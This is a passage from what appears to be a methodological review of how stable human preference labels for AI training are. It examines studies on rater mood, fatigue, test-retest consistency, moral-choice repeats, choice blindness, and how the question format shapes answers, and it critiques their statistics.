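Qiu and colleagues reported no significant difference in accuracy between moods when workers judged whether a review was positive or negative, the closest of the four tasks to preference labelling. Each of the 12 combinations of task and interface had 50 workers, of whom perhaps 11 were in an unpleasant mood. Two of the 12 comparisons had p-values around 0.03, which is weak evidence of an effect.

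People who say they are cheerful may also differ from others in ways unrelated to their mood that day. *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* describes three experiments on creative work in which workers whom the researchers primed to feel happy did better, while workers who only reported feeling happy did worse. If labelling works similarly, a study that only asks raters how they feel could get the direction of the effect wrong.

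### Labels that drift over time

Tiredness might show up in datasets that record the order of the labels. For CIFAR-10H, a set of labels for simple photographs, 2,571 people each labelled 200 images in a row. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one rater who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The researchers chose this rater and two others as clear examples of drift, so the case is weak evidence about the typical rater. The rater also did badly on the attention checks, and may have been bored rather than tired.

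There is less evidence on more subjective labels. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters judged whether instances of antithesis in research papers were annoying, with the items in random order. One rater's share of "annoying" labels was steady after the first fifth of the work. The other rater labelled two batches on different days. This rater's share was flat within each batch, but for items from 2026 papers it rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. That looks more like a change between days than fatigue within a session. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second began, which could have changed what the rater noticed.

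Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that labels in three datasets depended partly on what the rater had just seen. One rater for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed while relabelling that texts seemed less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. Researchers studying tiredness could easily mistake this kind of contrast for fatigue if they show every rater the same items in the same order.

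The most striking figures on timing come from Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last label, and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from guessing.

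| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour–1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who label a tweet within minutes of each other probably have similar energy levels and interpretations. But hunger and tiredness change over hours, and agreement does not fall between the second and third rows of the table. Agreement first drops when the labels are more than a minute apart, which is too soon for a change in bodily state.

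The 901 tweets in the first row are suspicious in themselves. The students typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so three people working separately should soon have drifted more than a minute apart. Instead, they stayed within a minute of one another for hundreds of tweets. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but they could have been talking in the same room. If so, their labels weren't independent, which would explain the near-perfect agreement.

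The comparison is also confounded with the stage of the project. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while the average time between labels grew from less than a day to more than 20 days. The sharpest drop in kappa came in the fifth batch, which coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. A busy student might spread the work over more days and also take less care, and memories of the initial training would be fading anyway. Comparing short and long gaps between labels within the same batch would help separate these explanations, but Abdulmumin and colleagues report no such comparison.

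They also found that two students' runs of identical labels grew longer as the project went on, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and they interpret this as the students switching to autopilot. With the dataset's final mix of labels, an attentive rater who saw tweets in random order would average about 1.6, so most of the increase could come from a change in how often each label was appropriate. The study also compares different people, so even a real effect of timing would not show that any one student would have answered differently on another day.

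### An experiment that would settle it

A test would need the same people to judge the same pairs of responses in two different states, with the order of the states randomized. Hunger is the easiest state to test. Healthy volunteers could complete one session after breakfast and another at the same time of day after skipping it, two weeks apart so that they forget most of the pairs. The software would randomize the order of the pairs and which response appears on the left. Raters should report their hunger only at the end, because drawing attention to a feeling may stop it from influencing judgement.

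A study could test the effect of tiredness by showing each pair early in one long session and late in the other. Mood is harder to test ethically. Qiu and colleagues considered it unethical to put workers in an unpleasant mood, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that stress experiments risk retraumatizing people. Comparing pleasant and neutral moods would be safer, but it wouldn't test their hypothesis about distress.

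Suppose every pair contains one response that is clearly more validating. Let c be the share of labels that change between sessions, and d the share that switch towards the validating response when the rater is hungry minus the share that switch away from it. For an 80% chance of detecting d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of repeated judgements needed is roughly

n = [1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²)]² / d²

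A repeated judgement here means one rater judging the same pair twice. The two raters who labelled antithesis changed 32 of 160 repeated labels, which suggests that c, the share of labels that change, is 0.20, though preference labels may be more or less stable. With that value, the formula gives a sample size of about 1,740 repeated judgements for detecting a shift of 3 percentage points.

That would be enough if every judgement were independent, but some raters will react to hunger more than others. If each rater judges 50 pairs and the correlation between one rater's changes is 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The correlation is a guess, and doubling it to 0.10 would raise the number of raters in the table's third row from 120 to about 205.

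| Shift to detect | Repeated judgements if independent | Raters needed, at 50 pairs each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 11 |
| 5 points | 625 | 43 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 120 |
| 2 points | 3,920 | 270 |

Recruiting more raters helps much more than giving each rater more pairs. With 200 pairs per rater, detecting a 3-point shift would still take about 95 raters. The 120-rater version needs 12,000 labels, which any large AI company could easily afford. It would easily detect a shift as large as the 15 points in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration. If the true shift were below 3 points and a fifth of a dataset's labels came from hungry raters, hunger would move the overall preference rate by less than 0.6 points.

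Hunger could also make raters less consistent without shifting their labels in the same direction, so the experiment needs a second group who eat breakfast before both sessions. On the same assumptions, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% in the share of labels that change between sessions would take about 75 raters in each group.

AI companies could use records they already hold to test whether tiredness changes raters' labels. Where the software assigns response pairs at random, they would need only timestamps and rater IDs to compare each rater's labels from early and late in the same shift.

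## How often does the same person answer differently when asked again?

People change some of their answers even when nobody tries to influence them. In one small test, people compared the same two chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same one about two-thirds of the time. In larger studies of moral choices, between 6% and 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice. For RLHF, how often answers change matters less than whether the changes follow a pattern, because even someone with a completely fixed preference would produce figures like these if they sometimes made mistakes.

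### Chatbot responses, three days apart

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model wrote both responses but had access to notes about the person for only one of them. People answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

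| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

A gap this large could easily arise by chance in so few comparisons, though it is plausible that people stick to strong preferences more than weak ones. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true overall rate of matching answers could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because only ten people supplied them. In some of the 24 mismatches, people may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides.

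Raters appeared much more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight raters scored the similarity of paired responses from 1 to 5. When they later rescored some pairs with the responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers counted disagreements. Raters repeated their exact score in only 16 of 24 cases (67%) for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. A one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as a disagreement in the memory study. Still, no similarity score jumped across the scale. Similarity scores may be steadier because raters can check how similar two texts are by looking at them, whereas a preference also depends on what the reader wants.

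### What a changed answer can show

Suppose a rater has a fixed preference for response A but picks it only 80% of the time. Two of her answers match if she picks A both times or B both times, which happens with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

This is exactly the rate in the memory study. But other kinds of rater would produce the same figure:

- A rater with a firm preference on 36% of pairs, who flips a coin on the other 64%, matches herself 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68% of the time.
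- A rater who always picks A when rested and always picks B when tired, and who is tired on one day in five, also matches herself 68% of the time on two randomly chosen days.

A rater may answer differently the second time because they made a mistake, because they have no preference and choose at random, or because their choice depends on how tired they are. The Bradley–Terry model can describe the first two cases, since a random choice corresponds to a pair with equal scores, but not the third. A simple repeat test can't distinguish between the three, so disagreement between repeats isn't enough to rule out a fixed preference with random noise.

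Variation that tracks a context can distinguish context-dependent preferences from random noise. If researchers recorded when each rater was tired, the rater in the last example would agree with herself every time her state was the same and never when it differed. The others would agree with themselves 68% of the time either way. The time between sessions is also useful evidence, because if raters have fixed preferences and constant noise, agreement should be the same after a day as after a month, apart from any answers they remember and repeat.

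The same arithmetic limits how well any model can predict a rater. A perfect model would predict 80% of the answers from the rater who slips, but only 68% from the rater who flips coins. The memory study kept only the "much better" pairs for its reward model, which then predicted 72.8% of people's preferences. With 74% repeat agreement on strong preferences, the highest possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so the model might have been close to the limit or well below it.

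### Choosing who gets a kidney

The largest repeat studies designed with AI training in mind used moral choices instead of chatbot responses. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people read about two fictional patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 pairs, and people completed up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize.

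The two experiments were small, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. On pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient, about 99% of a person's answers matched that person's most common answer. On contested pairs, the figure was between 86% and 90%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and used these weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. People changed their answers more when the two patients' scores were close. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this for someone with a fixed preference, since close scores mean choice probabilities near 50%. The same pattern would also appear if people had no ready answer to hard cases and worked one out each time, so the finding does little to show which explanation is right.

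To look beyond the six repeated pairs, the team trained a statistical model on each session's answers and checked how often two models made the same prediction across every possible pair of patients. To learn how much agreement to expect from a perfectly consistent person, they also applied a fixed rule to the same pairs that the participants had seen. In the second experiment, for example, the rule gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer and used the next feature only to break ties. The table gives the average agreement in each experiment for two types of model.

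| Models being compared | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 73–75% | 78–80% |
| Same person, different sessions | 80–81% | 83–85% |
| Perfectly consistent rule, different sessions | 88–89% | 89–90% |

Even with a perfectly consistent rule, the models agreed only about 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule. After accounting for this baseline, only about 5 to 9 of the 15 to 20 points of disagreement between people's sessions can be attributed to the people themselves.

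Boerstler and colleagues go too far in interpreting the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide. The invented rule produces no errors, so a person with fixed priorities who made occasional errors would also fall short of it. A better baseline would be a simulated person whose priorities never change but whose answers are as noisy as a real participant's.

### The larger kidney study

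In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with many more people. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed every attention check and completed at least three of the five sessions. These people are probably more careful than most. The patients now had eight features, including child dependents, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session.

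Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match their usual answer:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times they saw the pair

On average, between 6% and 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice, depending on the pair of patients. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

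These percentages aren't directly comparable with the memory study, which counted mismatches between two answers. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time would give the same answer twice only 68% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices look roughly as unstable as the comparisons of chatbot responses. The measure also overstates the consistency of people who answer at random. Each person saw a repeated pair between six and ten times, and the patient they chose more often counted as their usual choice. Someone choosing at random would therefore score about 62–66%, not 50%.

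Model stability measures whether a person seems to be using the same decision rule from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session's answers, had the models predict 10,000 random pairs, and corrected the overlap for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The formula corrects for chance agreement but not for the limits of 60 answers, as the perfectly consistent rule showed.

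The team then split people into four groups at the median of both measures. "Unstable" here only means less stable than the median participant.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted model | People | How the fitted model changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple at the start, then simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at the start, then simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Complex throughout |
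| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Most complex, with shifting weights on the features |

A model counts as simple if a few features account for most of the total importance. The researchers measured this with entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is feature k's share of that total. Entropy is 0 for someone who looks only at life expectancy and about 2.08 for someone who weighs all eight features equally.

Some of the 153 people in the fourth group may keep changing their priorities, but people with fixed priorities whose answers were partly random would show much the same pattern. Random answers also make the fitted weights change from session to session, and the study's measure of shifting weights adds up all the changes since the first session, so it can only grow.

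Keswani and colleagues next tested how well AI models could predict each group's answers. They trained a separate model on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on half of everyone's answers pooled together, but this model did worse than the individual models for every group.

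Given this gap, developers can expect worse predictions for some people than for others, but the models may still have learned the right preferences. If a fifth of someone's answers are random departures from a fixed preference, a model that has learned the preference perfectly will still get a fifth of the test answers wrong.

A more informative test trained models on one session and tracked their errors over later ones. If preferences are fixed and noise is constant, errors should not grow with time. Among people who were unstable on both measures, errors grew when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and the result for the second was borderline (p = 0.06). This is the best evidence in either kidney study that some people's preferences change, though growing carelessness would have the same effect. Training on the last session and predicting backwards would help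 to separate the two, because the earliest sessions should be the hardest to predict if preferences changed and the easiest if people grew careless.

### When practice changes the answer

In the two groups with stable answers, people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Tired people may have ignored everything except the features they cared about most. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them by making choices, in which case their later answers express a better-formed preference. We can't tell from the choices alone which happened, but it affects which answers a developer should use.

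Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied learning more directly in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. They asked 25 people, including psychologists, parents and teenagers, to identify 20 techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues. Everyone labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

On average across the techniques, people kept only about 65% of their original labels, though the total number of labels barely changed (1,821 against 1,816). They were most consistent on techniques that are easy to spot, such as making an outrageous request first so that the real one seems modest. They kept 75% of those labels, compared with 41% for "liking", a much vaguer category. Many of the changes replaced a broad label with a more specific one, which suggests that people were learning.

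Markiewicz and colleagues also found that AI models performed slightly better with the later labels. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 on a measure of overlap with the human labels when the examples used later labels, and 0.521 when they used earlier ones. But the researchers tested the models on labels from the middle of the project, and they had held a session to answer raters' questions just after the first round. The later labels may match the test labels better simply because both came after that session. Raters also had more practice by the last round, but found it more demanding and frustrating than the first.

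Someone can understand a set of labels well and still apply them differently when asked again. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the breaks in much the same places each time but often gave the episodes different labels, despite having devised the seven categories. One reader's results can't show what is typical.

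If practice improves judgement, perfect test–retest agreement isn't always desirable, because a rater who has learned something between sessions should change some answers. Raters can also agree with their earlier answers by repeating the same mistakes.

### Similar texts, different scores

Few preference datasets contain repeated items, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two that let them compare a person's scores for similar texts instead. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The PluriHarms scores aren't strictly preference labels, because they are judgements of requests, but they resemble the judgements used in safety training.

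The researchers used software that rates how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Among texts that the same person had scored, they looked for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

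Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues checked the 136 PRISM pairs and found that 70 had the same prompt but different responses, which people may have had good reason to score differently. In an appendix, they also report a much higher rate for PRISM at the same threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%), and they don't reconcile the two counts.

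The PluriHarms figure counts some expected differences in scores as inconsistency. The 673 pairs of scores came from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of these the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. In one pair, one request asked for a description of children tormenting a cat and the other asked for a more graphic version. Someone who scored the graphic version more than 15 points higher was counted as inconsistent, even though the researchers expected it to score higher. Differences in the expected direction account for 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent.

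The three remaining pairs were essentially the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

| Request | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
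| How to look for flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent on the app and the reactor, but the consequences for training differ. For the app, the changes went in both directions and almost entirely cancelled out, so averaging over many raters would remove most of the error. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points. If the two requests are equivalent, that is a shared error, which averaging would not remove. A sceptic could argue that they aren't equivalent, because the second wording mentions maximizing power output and so sounds less like sabotage. It would be harder to defend the rater who gave one wording 100 and the other 0.

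### Sorting the contradictions

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to those with the same prompt, response and model. This left 44 cases with scores 15 to 90 points apart, including the greeting that one rater scored 10, 50 and 100. They sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
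| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | An offer to drop the subject during a talk about slavery, scored 90 and 59 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

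The percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. All 44 cases were selected because the scores disagreed, so the analysis excluded cases in which people repeated their score. Some people also contributed more than one case. The greeting alone accounts for three pairs of conflicting scores.

The researchers sorted the cases by judgement, considering the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference in that case. Because the type of content helped determine the category, a strong link between the two was almost guaranteed. The researchers nevertheless treat one such link as evidence that the categories capture something real: all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other routine exchanges were classed as non-attitudes.

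They also didn't require the earlier conversation to match. People in PRISM scored replies as part of a conversation, so the same "You're welcome!" might deserve a high score after good advice and a low one after the model has ignored the question. Context is a less convincing explanation for differing scores on "Hello", which usually comes first.

The categories are still useful as a list of things that can go wrong, because each suggests a different remedy. For example, a rater who gives high marks to a reply that only repeats the prompt needs retraining rather than a clearer question. But two scores for one item are rarely enough to tell which remedy is needed.

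### Are consistent raters stricter?

The paper claims that inconsistency pushes safety judgements towards lower harm scores. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average score was −0.65. If the claim is right, developers who treat all raters equally are making their safety data more permissive.

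This analysis doesn't use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

A low ratio means a person gives similar scores to everything in a theme. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will have a higher ratio and look less consistent. Yet in their test on pairs of requests, the researchers expected people to score a graphic request higher than a mild one on the same theme.

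The scale's upper limit could also produce the link between consistency and severity. For example, a lenient rater and a strict rater might agree perfectly about which requests are worse and never contradict themselves, but the strict rater always scores requests 30 points higher than the lenient one, up to the maximum of 100.

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for five harmful requests | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 |
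| Scores for five harmless requests | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 |
| Variance among harmful requests | 250 | 80 |
| Variance among all ten | 917 | 684 |
| Inconsistency ratio for the harmful theme | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent only because three scores are at the top of the scale. Dividing by the rater's overall variance doesn't correct for this, because the harmless requests keep that variance high. But the result depends on which themes are included. If the harmless requests also formed a theme and we averaged the two ratios, the average would be 0.27 for the lenient rater and 0.24 for the strict one, and most of the difference between them would disappear.

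So the ceiling could create a correlation in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues found, but the example can't show how much of the real correlation it explains. They could test this by repeating the analysis without the themes where many scores are close to 100. If strict raters still looked more consistent on moderately harmful requests, the ceiling would be a much less likely explanation.

The paper also reports that removing the least consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from all of them, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't say how many requests the percentage is based on. The total would be about 91 if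 the 18.6% refers to the 17 changes, or about 150 if it refers to all 28.

Removing half of the raters at random would change some verdicts, because groups of five often split three to two on borderline requests. Without counting those reversals for comparison, we can't tell how many of the changes are related to consistency. A reversal also doesn't show which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

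### Carelessness and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these contradictions aren't simply due to inattention, because the contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They add that the inconsistencies depend on the wording and type of content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted a person's inconsistency ratio, so developers can't fix the problem by screening out a particular kind of rater.

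This reply is only partly convincing, because someone can pass every attention check and still answer a dull item, such as a greeting, carelessly. The kidney studies provide better evidence against carelessness as the main cause. In Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment, people took longer when they went against their usual choice on a contested pair. On one such pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. The software also asked them to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They seem to have been thinking hard about difficult cases and reaching different conclusions at different times.

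Another objection is that developers can already deal with inconsistency by extending the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how reliable each rater is, or how difficult each item is, and giving the noisier labels less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these extensions exist, and accept that if someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable. Their main reply is that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, whereas using a single noise term treats them as more or less the same.

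They also argue, correctly, that ordinary noise models can't easily handle errors that lean in one direction. This is the weaker half of their reply, because their evidence that the errors lean comes from the inconsistency ratio. The reactor requests are better evidence, since the change in wording moved the average and not just individual scores.

The distinction between categories would be more useful if researchers could draw it from the data. A model that estimates how noisy each item is would already give less weight to scores for greetings, without anyone having to decide whether they were non-attitudes. It would work less well for a rater whose answers depend on tiredness or wording, because the labels alone can't distinguish that rater from someone who makes random mistakes. The model would also need data on the conditions under which each answer was given.

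## How far do the question and its setting shape the answer?

The form and setting of a question are easier to study than the rater's state, because developers always know how they asked the question but rarely know whether the rater was tired. In experiments, telling people that their answers train an AI, or changing what they believe about the AI, has shifted their choices by roughly half a standard deviation, although none of those experiments used chatbot responses. Hearing chatbot responses instead of reading them can change which one people prefer. Raters usually fail to notice when someone swaps their choices, but this is weak evidence about whether their labels are stable.

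### Raters who didn't notice a swap

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. Psychologists demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to choose between photographs of faces and then secretly swapping the photographs. People missed 87% of the swaps and often gave confident reasons for a choice they had never made.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response the rater had rejected. The page had no A or B label and left out the other response,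 so raters had to rely on memory.

In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the rater didn't report a problem. One rater, given a prompt about why Lucifer is called the "morning star", picked a response about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next page instead showed a response with the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

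The missed swaps alone don't show that raters construct their preferences during the task, though Wu takes them as evidence of this. A rater could have a firm preference, forget which of two similar paragraphs she had just picked, and still pick the same one next week. Reporting a swap takes memory and a willingness to speak up. Testing whether her preference is stable would require showing her both responses again, which Wu leaves to future work. The missed swaps also put no wrong labels into a dataset, because raters had already made their choices when the deception began.

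The justifications give some idea of what the raters remembered.

| What the justification referred to | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| Content of the response the rater had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content of the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One rater praised a response for its details about what Columbus wanted to do, though those details appeared only in the response that was no longer on the page. When a justification matched only one response, that response was more often the one the rater had actually chosen. This fits raters having a preference but not reading the page carefully. The counts are a little uncertain, because AI models did most of the sorting and the final round of checks covered only justifications traced to the response on the page. Those checks moved 13 of them to other categories,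 so the split may have been about even beforehand.

Some raters probably noticed a swap and kept quiet. Eleven reported at least one during the task, and another nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps they didn't want to complain to the website that was paying them, or only worked it out when they looked back. The raters agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time, so many of the pairs may also have been close enough to make a swap easy to miss.

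The better argument for Wu's view comes from earlier work on faces and politics, in which swapped choices carried over into people's later choices and voting intentions. If raters behave the same way, telling them what they supposedly chose could change their later labels. This would show that preferences can be manipulated, but not that they drift on their own. Repeating Wu's experiment and having the raters judge the same pairs again a week later would test both. The unswapped pairs would measure ordinary stability, and any extra changes on the swapped pairs would measure the effect of the deception.

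### Scoring a response versus choosing between two

The gambling experiments found that people can prefer one bet when choosing and put a higher price on the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, made a similar comparison with chatbot responses. They took 720 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset and recruited 33 raters through a graduate computer science course. In one task, raters scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. The researchers converted the scores into choices by treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one.

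| Who and what is being compared | Same answer | Opposite answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, scoring and choosing | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two raters, both choosing | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |

A rater who changed format gave the same answer about as often as two different raters who used the same format. But the rater favoured opposite responses under the two formats in only 12% of cases. In another 28%, one format produced a preference and the other produced a tie. Some of these ties come from the five-point scale, where someone may give two responses a 4 but still like one slightly more.

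In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, agreement across formats is slightly stronger than agreement within a format, as the table shows. They describe it as weaker, but that is true only after they remove the pairs on which the two raters disagreed most, and removing those pairs is bound to make raters look more alike.

The study that changed the format had no group that did the same task twice. In the small memory study, where the format stayed the same, people preferred the same chatbot response 68% of the time after three days. If the raters in the format study were about as consistent, 32 of the 40 points of disagreement would have occurred anyway, and changing the format would account for only around eight. The two studies had different people and tasks, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the 40% is ordinary inconsistency.

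The gamblers' reversals also ran overwhelmingly in one direction, and no comparable pattern is visible here. The response listed first did slightly better in both formats, so changing the format doesn't seem to have shifted choices towards either position. This comparison can't show whether the format favoured, say, longer or more cautious responses, which would matter more for training.

The researchers also found that raters mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats (the correlation was 0.2). They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item. But with only two raters per pair, disagreement is partly luck, so we would expect a low correlation even if some pairs really were harder than others. Their more modest conclusion is safer. They found no sign that raters agree more when choosing than when scoring, although developers often prefer choosing because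 they expect better agreement.

### Reading a response versus hearing it

Developers of voice assistants often take preference data collected on text and convert the responses to speech. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people prefer the same responses in text and speech. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and randomly assigned 94 raters to read the responses or hear a synthetic voice speak them. Both groups read the preceding conversation as text. About nine people in each group scored every response on a 100-point slider, and the response with the higher average counted as the preferred one.

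The two groups picked the same winner on 53 of the 100 prompts, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But two separate groups of readers wouldn't agree perfectly either, and the main comparison includes no such baseline. We can estimate one. If the gaps between the paired responses follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the gaps from two groups have a correlation of ρ, then

chance of picking the same winner = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π

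The average text scores had a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would mean that another group of the same size would reproduce them exactly. Using 0.74 for ρ gives 76% agreement, far above 53%. That estimate is probably too high, because scores can be reliable when some prompts got two good responses and others got two bad ones. The gap between two responses to the same prompt is harder to measure. If its reliability were only 0.3, two groups of readers would agree 60% of the time. With 100 prompts, 53% isn't clearly different from 60%.

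A second analysis avoids this problem by estimating how much the gap between the responses changed with the format, beyond the variation among raters. The typical change was about 13 points, in favour of one response on some prompts and the other on the rest. This is better evidence of a real effect than the 53%. Adding more raters in the same format wouldn't remove the shift, because it is common to everyone who hears that prompt's responses.

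The groups disagreed most on the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn of the conversation. The winner changed 68% of the time on these prompts, against 35% for self-contained ones. Random error alone would change the winner at most half the time on average, so the 68% rate suggests a systematic cause. But with so few prompts, chance would produce a result this far from half about one time in 25, so the finding needs to be replicated.

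Other differences were consistent across prompts. Longer responses got higher scores in both formats, but length helped about 40% more in text, perhaps because listeners can't see at a glance how long a response is. Listeners also declared a winner when the two scores were closer, at 28 points apart on average compared with 42 for readers. A developer who treated any gap under 30 points as a tie would therefore discard many more real preferences from listeners than from readers. A more expressive voice closed roughly 61% of this difference between listeners and readers, so results can also vary within audio.

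Whichever response came second scored about 2.6 points higher, in both text and audio. Raters saw or heard the responses one after the other, so this may not apply when both responses are on screen together.

Of the influences in this section, developers have most reason to preserve the effect of switching from text to audio. A long list may be useful on a page but tiresome when read aloud, so someone can score it differently in the two formats without contradicting herself. It would be a mistake to train a voice assistant on labels from people who read the responses without checking those labels first.

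### Knowing that the answers train an AI

People also change their answers depending on how they think the answers will be used. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) studied this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so someone who only wanted money would accept even $1. But many people reject low offers, apparently to punish unfairness.

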